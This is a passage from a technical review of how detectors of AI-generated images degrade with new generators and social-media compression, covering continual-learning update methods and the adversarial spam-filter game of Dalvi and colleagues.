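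Changes in the type of network do not fully explain the results either. Epstein and colleagues' detector caught few pictures from GLIDE, although GLIDE and the two generators in the training data were all diffusion models with the same basic type of network. Those two had learned from narrow collections of photographs, whereas GLIDE made pictures of any subject from text. When another generator, DiT, replaced that network with a transformer, the AUC stayed at 0.98 or above. DiT uses Stable Diffusion's decoder to turn its output into pixels, and the detector had by then been trained on Stable Diffusion. If the trace comes largely from the decoder, as Corvi and colleagues' measurements suggest, replacing the decoder alone could severely affect detection, even though a company could change most of the generator with little effect.

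Time still matters indirectly, because more new generator designs appear the longer a detector is left unchanged. Average performance would then fall over several years, as Ren and colleagues found, without a steady loss each month. None of these studies tested one unchanged detector at regular intervals on comparable pictures, so they don't give a monthly rate of decay. The drop on a single new generator can be extreme, as when FOX's AUC fell from 0.999 on FLUX.1 to 0.536 on FLUX.2 Klein, a later model from the same company.

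## Image detectors tested on pictures posted from 2023 to 2025

Pictures on social media carry a date, so researchers can test one unchanged detector on pictures from several years. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) did this in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, testing three image detectors and three vision-language models (general-purpose AI models that accept pictures as well as text) on pictures from X, formerly Twitter. All six caught a smaller share of the AI-generated pictures from late 2025 than of those from early 2023.

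### How the researchers chose and labelled the pictures

X's Community Notes system lets users write notes on posts they consider misleading. X displays a note only if raters from different political camps agree that it helps. To build a dataset called CONVEX, Chrysidis and colleagues collected 1.8 million notes, displayed or not, and searched them for words such as "photo". CONVEX contains 66,135 pairs of a note and a post with an image, and also covers videos.

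They then sorted the images into miscaptioned (a real picture in a misleading context), edited and AI-generated. Each image got one label based on keywords in the note and another from Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model, which received the image, the post and the note. If the two labels disagreed, Gemma labeled the image again with the keyword label as a hint, and they used the majority label of the three.

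The test used all 10,866 images labeled "AI-generated" from 2023 to 2025: 1,524 from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. The researchers drew an equal number of miscaptioned images from each year to serve as real pictures. The three detectors, SPAI, RINE and B-Free, used their published weights and fixed thresholds. The vision-language models, Gemma 3, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini, had to answer "AI" or "real" from the image alone.

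### Detection rates from early 2023 to late 2025

| Model | Detection rate, all years | False alarm rate, all years | Detection rate, early 2023 | Detection rate, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 27.8% | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | 70.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 61.1% | 45.7% |
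| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | – | – |

Chrysidis and colleagues show the half-yearly results for SPAI and GPT-5-mini only in a graph. They report that the six models declined by roughly 16 to 36 percentage points and that false alarm rates stayed within a narrow range.

RINE's overall accuracy fell from 74.2% in early 2023 to 54.0% in late 2025. If each half-year contained as many real pictures as AI-generated ones, the share of real pictures it wrongly flagged rose from about 26% to 31%. These shares are estimates, because the researchers matched the two kinds of picture by year, not by half-year. They suggest that RINE was little better than chance by late 2025, when it flagged 39% of AI-generated pictures and about 31% of real ones.

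A new threshold would not have helped much. Under the same bell-curve assumption as in the estimates for Stable Diffusion 3.5,

AUC = Φ((Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)) / √2)

RINE's AUC fell from about 0.82 on pictures posted in early 2023 to 0.56 on those posted in late 2025, and Gemma 3's fell from about 0.84 to 0.71. But the best detector in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test kept an AUC of 0.966.

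The detectors and the vision-language models seem to use different cues. All three detectors missed a clean-looking picture of the Pope with a rainbow flag, which the vision-language models recognised as AI-generated, perhaps because the scene is implausible. The detectors caught a picture that appears to show former President Biden in a plausible scene, but the vision-language models missed it. Both groups were less accurate on the newer pictures, so those pictures probably had fewer visible mistakes as well as different statistical traces.

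### Picture date and detector age

The half-years in this test refer to the date of the post. They do not show how long a detector had been in service, because Chrysidis and colleagues ran every model in a single version on pictures from all three years. Some of the models did not exist when people posted the early pictures. Whether the decline counts as decay therefore depends on what each model had learned from:

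- **RINE** dates from February 2024. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, trained it only on images from ProGAN, a generator from 2017, and matching real images. It uses features from CLIP, a vision model from 2021.
- **B-Free** dates from December 2024. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, trained it on 51,517 photographs and 309,102 altered versions of them, which they made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a generator from 2022.
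- **SPAI** dates from 2025. It learns the frequency patterns of real images and compares different frequency ranges of a picture, according to *FiSeR* (2026).
- **The vision-language models** came out in 2025. Their makers trained them on large amounts of material from the web, which may include pictures from this test.

The results for RINE and B-Free come closest to showing how a detector performs if it is never retrained. Both were trained on generators older than the test pictures, and a detector with fixed weights classifies a 2023 picture the same way whether it is run in 2023 or 2026. Their decline is therefore a fair measure of how much worse a detector trained on old generators performs on newer pictures.

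These results are a poorer guide to what users of B-Free experienced. B-Free was released in December 2024, so its users never had the 70.7% detection rate from early 2023, and part of the decline had probably already happened. Guillaro and colleagues also chose between versions of B-Free using images from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both from 2024, which someone building the detector in 2022 could not have done.

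RINE exists in more than one version, and Chrysidis and colleagues do not name the one they used. The version affects accuracy. In tests by Guillaro and colleagues, RINE had a balanced accuracy of 65.0% after training on ProGAN and 75.7% after training on Latent Diffusion. Both generators are older than the CONVEX pictures, so the comparison over time holds for either version. Chrysidis and colleagues also used a different cutoff from Koutlis and Papadopoulos, counting a picture as AI-generated when RINE reported at least "moderate evidence" rather than when its score passed 0.5.

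A vision-language model from 2025 may have learned from a famous fake of 2023, or from articles that exposed it, but not from pictures posted after its training ended. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that such overlap with the training data may have influenced the results. It could have raised Gemma 3's detection rate for early 2023 and so exaggerated its decline. It can't explain RINE's decline, because neither CLIP's training data nor the ProGAN images could have included a fake from 2023.

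A picture can also be posted long after it was made. A fake made in 2023 and reposted in 2025 counts as a picture from 2025. Such reposts would make the later pictures more like the earlier ones and hide part of the effect of new generators, unless the extra copying made the reposts harder to detect.

### Label errors and selection

Chrysidis and colleagues checked 100 of the images that their procedure had labelled AI-generated and agreed with 91 of the labels, and they agreed with 92% of the "miscaptioned" labels. Labelling errors at a constant rate would make the measured decline in detection smaller than the true one. If 9% of the supposed AI pictures were real in every half-year, and RINE flagged these as often as other real pictures, its true detection rate fell from about 79% to 40%, slightly more than the measured drop.

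Labeling errors would have to increase enormously to produce a false decline. Wrong labels alone could lower RINE's detection rate from 75% to 39% only if about four fifths of the late-2025 pictures labeled "AI-generated" were real. The researchers drew their 100 images in proportion to each year's share of the pictures, so about half should date from 2025. They disagreed with only nine labels in total.

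The error rate in CONVEX's labels may rise a little over time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May – For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit forum whose members guess whether pictures and videos are real. The odds that they would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. If the people who write Community Notes became similarly suspicious, CONVEX would contain more mislabelled photographs in 2025 than in 2023. The manual check does not rule this out, because the human checkers may have become more suspicious too.

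Most of the labels also lack the support of other X users. Raters reached a consensus on notes for only about 30% of the posts with AI-generated images, but the test included images from all of these posts. Some users based their notes on AI tools. Grok accounted for 46.8% of the mentions of specific AI systems in the image notes, often through a link to one of its answers. Both Grok and Gemma 3 may look more accurate than they are, because Grok influenced some of the labels that the researchers used to test another version of it, and Gemma 3 helped to label the whole collection.

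CONVEX can't include AI-generated pictures that nobody questioned, and it leaves out harmless AI art and advertising, so the detection rates apply only to pictures that somebody found misleading. How people recognized these pictures may have changed over the three years. In 2023, an extra finger might have been enough to show that a picture was fake, while by 2025 a note writer may have needed a satellite photograph of the place.

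The figure for early 2023 may rest on few pictures, because X introduced notes on images only in May 2023 and the whole year supplied just 1,524 AI-generated images. If the figure were based on 300 pictures, a detection rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. That margin is too small to explain a drop of 35 points, but it makes the exact starting point uncertain.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain RINE's decline. The researchers also had no obvious bias towards finding a decline, since one of them, Symeon Papadopoulos, helped develop both RINE and SPAI.

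### How resharing affects detection

Each time people repost a picture, compression and resizing can further weaken the trace that detectors look for. *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images* (Karageogiou, Bammey and colleagues, 2024) measured this with four fakes that fact-checkers had exposed, one showing the Pope and three supposedly showing events of the Israel–Hamas war. The researchers found 955 different files of these pictures, posted online over periods of three to ten months.

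Removing copies with added text, memes and other obvious changes left 713. Between the earliest quarter of these copies and the latest quarter, each tested with the same real photographs, the AUC of 12 detectors fell by an average of 3.2% of its earlier value. DMID, the best of them, fell from 0.844 to 0.802, while RINE hardly changed, going from 0.760 to 0.753. Two detectors improved slightly.

The test included only four fakes, and the results depended far more on which picture was tested than on how old the copy was. RINE's AUC was 0.517 on the Pope picture and 0.900 on one of the war pictures.

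Resharing could still reduce accuracy even though the decline between the two quarters was small, because the earliest copies had already been through at least one platform. Guillaro and colleagues followed about 1,400 copies of real and fake viral pictures for 100 days and found that accuracy dropped within the first day. After that, most detectors stayed below 70%. B-Free remained at about 92%, probably because its makers had trained it on heavily altered pictures.

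A later study used more pictures and got a lower figure for B-Free. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, collected 9,646 copies of 162 viral pictures, 75 of them fake. On a randomly chosen copy, B-Free had a balanced accuracy of 78.4%, and the average for six detectors was 63.4%.

They also imitated resharing in the laboratory by randomly cropping, resizing and compressing pictures up to five times. B-Free's balanced accuracy fell from 97.3% on pictures that had gone through one round to 88.4% on a random copy from any round, a drop of about 9 points caused by the processing alone.

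Resharing may help explain why B-Free did poorly on CONVEX even at the start. It had reached 97.3% balanced accuracy on WildRF's Twitter pictures, which were found through tags. People who tag their own AI pictures often post them soon after making them, whereas a misleading picture may have passed through several accounts before anyone writes a note about it.

Resharing could cause a decline over time only if the pictures from 2025 had been processed more than those from 2023. Chrysidis and colleagues did not measure picture quality, so resharing may have had some effect.

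### Separating compression from new generators

In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) tested the two causes separately. They trained six detectors on pictures from StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that had never been on a social network. They then tested the detectors on other pictures, before and after uploading those pictures to Facebook, X and Telegram. The table shows detection rates for SDXL, whose pictures were used in training, and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD 3), whose pictures were not.

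| Detector | SDXL, original | SDXL, from X | SD 3, original | SD 3, from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-D | 100% | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| P2G | 100% | 98% | 87% | 77% |
| R50-ND | 100% | 100% | 64% | 51% |
| R50-E2P | 99% | 95% | 63% | 38% |
| NPR | 100% | 62% | 55% | 12% |
| MISLNet | 99% | 98% | 32% | 56% |

Every detector lost at least 13 points because of the new generator. Five of the six lost at most 4 points from the upload to X on SDXL, but often more on SD 3. R50-E2P, for example, lost 4 points on SDXL and 25 on SD 3. Compression thus seems to do more damage when a detector barely recognises a generator's images, so the decline in CONVEX cannot be divided neatly between the new generator and compression.

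MISLNet's improvement on SD 3 is misleading because the detector also flagged more real pictures as AI-generated. Its false alarm rate on portrait photographs rose from 1% to 30% after they were uploaded to X.

The results also depend on the kind of picture and the platform. P2G, which was trained without compressed pictures, caught 93% of the original StyleGAN2 faces, but only 17% after they were uploaded to X and 2% after they were uploaded to Facebook. X shrinks pictures to 1,200 pixels wide and saves them at a JPEG quality of 87 out of 100. Facebook shrinks them to 720 pixels and uses qualities from 61 to 92.

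Heavier compression can make a detector fail completely. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents AIGIBench, a set of 25 tests for detectors. The team retrained 11 detectors on pictures from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they saved the test pictures at a JPEG quality of 50, the average detection rate fell from 63.0% to zero for SAFE, the most accurate detector, and from 71.5% to 33.0% for CLIPDetection. This is a severe test, because X normally uses a much higher quality than 50.

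One of the 25 tests uses pictures from X, Facebook and Reddit that Li and colleagues found through hashtags such as #aiart. The table compares this test with tests on pictures that they obtained from the generators.

| Detector | FLUX.1 | Midjourney v6 | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3 | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 99.8% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 1.8% | 16.4% |
| AIDE | 90.0% | 79.8% | 93.9% | 24.5% | 18.4% |
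| CLIPDetection | 86.6% | 80.6% | 84.2% | 75.2% | 55.5% |

SAFE caught nearly all pictures from three recent generators it had never trained on, so unfamiliar generators alone probably don't explain why it caught only 16.4% on social media. Compression probably accounts for much of the gap. But nobody knows which generators made the social media pictures, and if many came from DALL-E 3, SAFE would have missed them even without compression. CLIPDetection's 55.5% is unimpressive because it also flagged 46.7% of the real pictures in that test.

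Detectors have improved since then. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 85.8% on AIGIBench, compared with 79.9% for SAFE. *HEDGE* (2026), which combines several detectors, reached about 99% on WildRF's pictures from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. This result shows that a detector can withstand a platform's processing, but WildRF dates from 2024, so it doesn't test detectors on images from 2025 generators.

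In CONVEX, new generators are a more likely cause of most of the decline than X's own compression, which affected early and late pictures alike unless X changed its settings. The number of notes on AI-generated images also rose after new generators became widely available, including GPT-4o's autoregressive image generator, which became free to use in April 2025. Neither RINE nor B-Free had been trained on images from autoregressive generators. Guillaro and colleagues had warned in 2024 that B-Free would very likely fail on images from a generator that used a completely different process.

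Retraining on a new generator's pictures can address this part of the loss, but it would not fix the loss from compression if those pictures came straight from the generator. NPR already caught every original SDXL picture, but only 21% of them after an upload to Facebook. Training it on more originals would hardly have helped. Its makers would have had to add compressed and resized copies, and real pictures processed the same way.

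An operator can also recover some of the loss without retraining by looking for better copies of a picture. Karageogiou and colleagues replaced the score of a late copy with the average score of the earliest copies they could find, which raised RINE's AUC from 0.737 to 0.771. In 2026, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues combined the scores of all available copies, giving less weight to those of poor quality. This raised B-Free's balanced accuracy on viral pictures from 78.4% for a single random copy to 86.1%. Both methods work only once a picture has spread, so they can't help a platform that has to judge the first upload.

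## Experiments in updating image detectors

The simplest way to update an image detector is to continue training it on pictures from the newest generator, along with some real photographs. The detector then usually gets better at recognising that generator's pictures but often gets worse at recognising those from older generators, which matters because old fakes keep circulating.

### Training on the newest generator alone

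In *LiteUpdate*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained three detectors on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, then continued training them on 1,000 randomly chosen samples for one newer generator at a time. The table shows three of the results.

| Detector and new generator | Stable Diffusion 2.1, before | After | New generator, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, DALL-E 3 | 91.4% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 81.4% |
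| FreqNet, FLUX | 86.8% | 70.1% | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| AIDE, DALL-E 3 | 98.3% | 97.1% | 84.5% | 90.1% |

NPR gained 24 points on DALL-E 3 but lost 20 on the old generator, so its average hardly improved. FreqNet lost four times as much on the old generator as it gained on the new one. AIDE lost little on the old generator in this case, but it lost 12 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1 when the new generator was FLUX.

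Forgetting can also reverse. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, trained a detector on eight generators in turn without using any method to prevent forgetting. After the fourth, a face-swapping program, its average accuracy on the generators it had trained on so far had fallen to 69.5%. After the eighth, that average had risen to 96.9%, although the detector had not trained on the earlier generators again.

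Cai and colleagues found one reason such losses can be temporary. As they trained their detector on new generators, its AUC on Imagen 3 stayed high but its accuracy fell, because the training had moved the boundary between real and generated images. Realigning the boundary recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### How researchers measure forgetting

Most of these experiments record their results in an accuracy matrix, where B(i, j) is the detector's accuracy on generator j after it trains on generator i. In this invented example, a detector learns generators A, B and C in that order.

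| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 94% | 72% | 60% |
| After training on B | 96% | 95% | 68% |
| After training on C | 82% | 91% | 97% |

With T generators, the two usual summaries are

average accuracy = 1/T × Σ B(T, j), summed from j = 1 to T

average forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [B(j, j) − B(T, j)], summed from j = 1 to T − 1

The average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (82 + 91 + 97)/3, or 90%. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on an older generator from just after the detector learned it to the end of training. The detector lost 12 points on A and 4 on B, so its average forgetting is 8 points. Cai and colleagues measure the drop from the best earlier accuracy instead. For A that is 96%, which raises the average forgetting to 9 points.

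The forgetting figure means little without the accuracy on new generators, because a detector can score well on it by learning almost nothing from an update. Both summaries leave out the entries above the diagonal (72%, 60% and 68%), which give the accuracy on generators the detector has not yet trained on. Users would get that accuracy between a generator's release and the next update.

### Replay, separate modules and protected weights

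The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old pictures into each update. Epstein and colleagues kept all their old pictures, but this makes the collection and the training time grow with every generator. Other researchers keep a small sample. Cai and colleagues store 50 real and 50 generated images for each generator and use them only to refit the detector's last layer. Their detector's average forgetting after eight generators was 0.39 points, compared with 0.70 for a version that stored no images but had other protection against forgetting.

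Another approach is to freeze the existing detector and train a small separate module for each new generator, so new training can't overwrite what the detector has already learned. But the detector then has to select a module for every picture, and it may select the wrong one.

A third approach limits changes to important weights. After each update, the program estimates how strongly each weight affects the detector's decisions on the generators it has learned. The next update can change unimportant weights freely, but important ones only slightly or only in directions that should not disturb the old decisions. In *SAIDO*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this method on nine generators without storing old images. Average forgetting was 3.9 points, compared with 11.2 for ordinary training on each new generator. SAIDO also has separate modules for different kinds of scene, so the limits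 on weights may not account for the whole improvement.

Finally, researchers can average a detector's weights from before and after an update. The averaged detector usually performs between the two, with less forgetting than the updated version and better accuracy on the new generator than the original detector.

### Updating whenever accuracy fell below 90%

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, combined replay, limits on important weights and weight averaging. They ordered 27 generators by release date, from ProGAN in October 2017 to FLUX.1 in August 2024. They first trained their detector on about 360,000 samples from ProGAN, then updated it whenever its accuracy on newer generators fell below 90%.

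Each update used 100 to 1,000 training samples from the new generator and a fixed store of 500 older samples. The program then averaged the detector's old and new weights, counting the old weights for (T − 1)/T and the new ones for 1/T, where T is the number of generators learned, including the newest. Later updates therefore changed the detector less.

The table lists the 13 generators in the updating sequence. The "before" column gives the accuracy of the detector without any updates. The last column gives the average accuracy on ProGAN and all the generators learned up to that point.

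| Generator | Date in the study | Training samples | Accuracy before any update | Average after its update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake (face swaps) | Nov 2017 | 270 | 72.2% | 99.1% |
| BigGAN | Sep 2018 | 200 | 92.7% | 99.1% |
| StyleGAN2 | Dec 2019 | 799 | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| DDPM | Jun 2020 | 1,000 | 69.4% | 98.4% |
| ADM | May 2021 | 1,000 | 52.4% | 97.3% |
| DALL-E | Dec 2021 | 100 | 92.1% | 96.1% |
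| GLIDE | Dec 2021 | 600 | 58.5% | 96.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Apr 2022 | 600 | 84.5% | 94.9% |
| Midjourney | Jul 2022 | 600 | 59.4% | 93.5% |
| VQ-Diffusion | Aug 2022 | 600 | 88.7% | 96.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Nov 2022 | 500 | 60.1% | 87.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Jul 2023 | 500 | 53.0% | 89.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Feb 2024 | 500 | 68.6% | 92.3% |

Without updates, the detector's average accuracy on ProGAN and these 13 generators was about 74%. After all the updates, it was 92.3%. Training only on the newest generator at each of the 13 updates gave 73.9%, about the same as not updating.

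Some of the 13 updates may not have been triggered by the 90% rule. Wang and colleagues write that the sequence follows from the rule, but they do not publish the accuracy that triggered each update. The original detector scored below 90% on 11 of the generators but above 90% on BigGAN and DALL-E. Those two fit the rule only if earlier updates had made the detector worse at recognising them, which could have happened through forgetting.

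The original detector also scored below 90% on ten generators that are not in the sequence, including SDXL-Turbo (53.4%) and FLUX.1 (74.2%). Under the rule, earlier updates must have raised its accuracy on all ten to at least 90%. Wang and colleagues also used the same 13 generators for every competing method, although each method would have fallen below 90% at different points. The sequence is therefore more like a fixed test than a record of live monitoring.

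If all 13 updates were triggered, they came an average of 6.25 months apart over the 75 months from November 2017 to February 2024. Without BigGAN and DALL-E, the average is 7.5 months. Individual gaps ranged from zero to 15 months, and six of the updates fell between December 2021 and November 2022. Some of the dates are doubtful, since AI-GenBench dates Stable Diffusion 1.4 to August 2022 or later. Changing that date would alter individual gaps but not the average, which depends only on the first and last dates and the number of updates. A collection with more generators would probably have triggered more updates.

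File format may have caused two of the updates. The pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL were JPEGs, while those from the other generators in the sequence were PNGs, a format that does not discard detail. The detector SAFE scored 93.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 49.9% on version 2.1, but 83.6% on the newer version 3. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to compression. Their own detector's average forgetting rose from 1.6 to 13.2 points with the first JPEG generator. A detector trained on compressed pictures from the start might have needed fewer updates.

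### Ten images per generator

Peng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoKnow*, used far fewer images from each new generator. Most of the team work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. EvoKnow freezes a detector built on the large vision model DINOv3 and handles each new generator in three steps:

1. Train a new module on ten generated images and 1,000 real ones, leaving the older modules unchanged.
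2. Update a router, a small program that chooses which module will judge a picture. It needs only running totals from the earlier images, so the old fakes can be deleted.
3. Send each incoming picture to the module that the router selects.

Training a module took about 86 seconds on one graphics processor. Over the 14 generators, the saved detector grew from 1,280 to 1,527 megabytes. Peng and colleagues used the same sequence of generators as Wang and colleagues, including ProGAN, so the table can compare several methods. The table's first row is calculated from the detector's starting accuracies.

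| Method | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 74.1% | – |
| Newest generator only | 73.9% | 23.0 |
| Limits on important weights only (EWC) | 78.1% | 21.5 |
| Replay of 10% of old samples | 90.7% | 12.1 |
| Wang and colleagues' combination | 92.3% | 8.9 |
| EvoKnow | 94.3% | 4.3 |
| Retraining from scratch on everything | 96.0% | 1.8 |

Some of the forgetting figures can't be exact. By the definitions above, average accuracy immediately after each update equals the final average plus 13/14 of the forgetting. That gives impossible values of 100.6% for Wang and colleagues' method and 101.9% for replay. EvoKnow's figures give 98.3%, which is possible.

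EvoKnow's exact forgetting figure is 4.32 points. Its modules don't change after training, so all of this forgetting must come from changes in which modules the router selects as more are added. EvoKnow also started from a newer and larger vision model than the other methods in the table. In a fairer comparison, Peng and colleagues gave Wang and colleagues' method the same vision model and ten images per generator, and EvoKnow still had higher accuracy and less forgetting.

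Ten images do not always have the same effect. In one experiment, EvoKnow's accuracy on the generator ADM rose from 78.1% to 96.2%. In another, where the generators arrived in a different order, it reached only about 84%. Peng and colleagues also varied the number of images and tested the detector on a separate collection:

| Images per new generator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% |
| 10 | 97.8% |
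| 50 | 98.0% |
| 100 | 98.8% |
| 300 | 98.8% |

The first ten images removed nearly half of the errors, and going from 100 to 300 made almost no difference. The starting detector was already very accurate on this collection, which left little room for improvement. A weaker detector may need more images.

Choosing the images carefully can also reduce how many are needed. LiteUpdate selects images near the old detector's decision boundary, mostly ones the detector narrowly misclassified, and gives their text prompts to the new generator. It then averages the weights of three versions of the detector: the old one (60%), one trained on the chosen images (20%), and one trained on random images (20%). With the detector AIDE, 1,000 chosen images worked about as well as 5,000 random ones.

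LiteUpdate raised the AIDE detector's accuracy on Midjourney images from 77.7% to 90.4%, while its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images fell only from 98.3% to 95.7%. It helped the FreqNet detector much less. After an update for DALL-E 3, FreqNet's accuracy on that generator's images rose by less than one percentage point, though it lost almost none of its earlier detection ability.

### Combining fact-checked fakes with images from new generators

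Pictures taken straight from a generator lack the compression, cropping and editing that they undergo online. Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, therefore added fakes that fact-checkers had exposed. Their program collects these automatically:

1. It retrieves articles from fact-checking databases. Of 3,841 articles, a language model judged that 1,539 concerned AI-generated images, and it wrote a description of each image they mentioned.
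2. It downloads the pictures linked to those articles, 10,387 in all.
3. A vision-language model compares the pictures with the descriptions. The program keeps close matches and other pictures that look similar to them, which left 2,884 images from 2025.
4. Another model cuts the picture out of screenshots and removes parts of the website around it.
5. The program pairs the fakes with similar-looking real photographs from a pool of 213,674, collected from news sites and the social media accounts of news organisations.

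Pantsios and colleagues checked about 300 of the images by hand and found that 92% of the labels were correct. Some of the mislabeled images were real photographs that people had reused in a false context. The team also made 5,439 images with 19 recent generators, at most 305 from each, and kept a tenth of them for testing. Each update also included training on 5% of the older data.

The experiment started with versions of RINE and SPAI whose training data already included pictures from social media. The update raised average accuracy over nine test sets from 75.5% to 84.6% for SPAI (9.14 points) and from 72.5% to 80.5% for RINE (8.0 points). One of the test sets contains other pictures from the 19 generators used in the update. Without that set, the gains are 7.2 points for SPAI and 6.5 for RINE.

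Much of SPAI's gain probably came from a better threshold, because its average AUC rose only from 0.903 to 0.923. By the bell-curve formula used for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an AUC of 0.903 would allow roughly 82% accuracy with the best threshold for each test set. RINE's AUC rose more, from 0.837 to 0.910, so retraining also made it better at separating fakes from photographs.

The next table shows what each part of the training data contributed to RINE's accuracy. Chameleon is the collection of realistic pictures mentioned earlier.

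| Training data for the update | The 19 new generators | Chameleon | Average of nine test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 71.7% | 79.6% | 72.5% |
| Fact-checked fakes, with replay | 78.6% | 81.0% | 77.8% |
| New generators, with replay | 91.2% | 75.9% | 78.4% |
| Both, without replay | 87.3% | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Both, with replay | 92.1% | 78.6% | 80.5% |

Training on images from the new generators improved accuracy most on those generators but lowered it on Chameleon. Training on the fact-checked fakes improved accuracy on both, even without images made specially for the update. Replay prevented most of the loss on Chameleon. The overall average reached 75.9% with a tenth of the new training data and 79.9% with half, close to the result with all of it.

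Pantsios and colleagues also simulated an update every three months in 2025. RINE's average AUC rose by 3.5 points after the March update and 3.6 after the June one, fell by 0.6 in September and rose by 0.8 in December. The early updates also helped with later generators. After the March update, accuracy on Imagen 4, which came out in May, was 26 points higher, but the test included only 31 pictures from that generator, so the gain amounts to eight pictures. The simulation tested no other update interval.

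### Labels, known generators and old photographs

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which pictures were fake because they had taken them from a generator or a labelled collection. A platform does not know this about its users' uploads. To apply the 90% rule, it would need labelled pictures from each new generator to tell whether accuracy had fallen. Mishra and Stamp's trigger for malware classifiers works without labels, but none of these image experiments used one like it. The fact-check pipeline produces its own labels, about 8% of them wrong, but only after a fact-checker has written about a picture.

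The researchers also usually knew which generator had made each picture and introduced the generators one at a time. To train each module, EvoKnow needs images from one known generator or type of generator. On a social network, pictures from many generators arrive together, some from private or modified models that the detector's makers cannot use. The fact-checked fakes are closer to these conditions because the pipeline collects them without identifying the generator.

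Researchers often give less attention to real photographs than to fakes. LiteUpdate takes its real pictures from MSCOCO, a collection from 2014, and EvoKnow draws them from a fixed pool. Hu and colleagues preserve what a detector has learned about real images because, they say, the features of those images are "more compact and stable" than those of fakes. *Towards Extensible Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2025) bases its method on a similar assumption. But real photographs also change as phones and image-processing software change, and spam filters that received new examples of only one class learned to recognise a message's date rather than whether it was spam.

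Pantsios and colleagues did collect new photographs, but all of them date from August to December 2025. If the simulated March and June updates used these photographs, they paired earlier fakes with later photographs. None of the experiments measured how much worse a detector performs when its makers update the fakes in its training data but not the photographs.

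## What image generation shares with malware and spam, and where it differs

Companies release new image generators whether or not anyone retrains a detector, whereas spammers often change their messages because a filter has started to catch them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between filter and spammer in which every change carries a penalty. Only part of that game applies to images, and the differences affect how long a detector update stays useful.

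### A filter, a spammer and the cheapest change

The game has three moves:

1. The filter's maker trains a filter on ordinary mail.
2. For each message that the filter would stop, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets it through. If even the cheapest set costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer leaves the message as it is.
3. The filter's maker works out which changes the spammer would make and corrects the filter for them.

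Dalvi and colleagues used a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the scores of the words in a message, much as SpamAssassin adds up the scores of its rules. A word's score is the logarithm of how many times more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, so words typical of legitimate mail have negative scores.

In the following invented example, a message scores 4.0 points above the threshold, and the spammer gains 20 units if it gets through.

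| Possible change | Lowers the score by | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add "attached" | 1.4 | 1 |
| Add "regards" | 1.2 | 1 |
| Replace "winner" with "recipient" | 2.6 | 4 |
| Remove the link to the shop | 4.5 | 25 |

Adding all three words lowers the score by 4.1 points and reduces the spammer's gain by 3 units, to 17. Replacing "winner" and adding "meeting" would also work, but would reduce the gain by 5. Removing the link would lose the spammer more than the message is worth, because readers could no longer buy anything.

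The filter's maker can do the same calculation. A message that scores just below the spam threshold and contains "meeting", "attached" and "regards" may be legitimate or a disguised advertisement. The corrected filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one, and compares the total with the probability that the message is legitimate.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

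| Filter and spam | Spam missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unchanged spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Corrected filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Corrected filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The added words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and correcting the filter restored its performance. A real filter would probably recover less, because in the experiment each side knew what the other stood to lose from each choice, and the spammer did not expect a correction.

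When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, the game in which the spammer added words never settled. The added words became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Those words then stopped counting against a message, and the spammer could use them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

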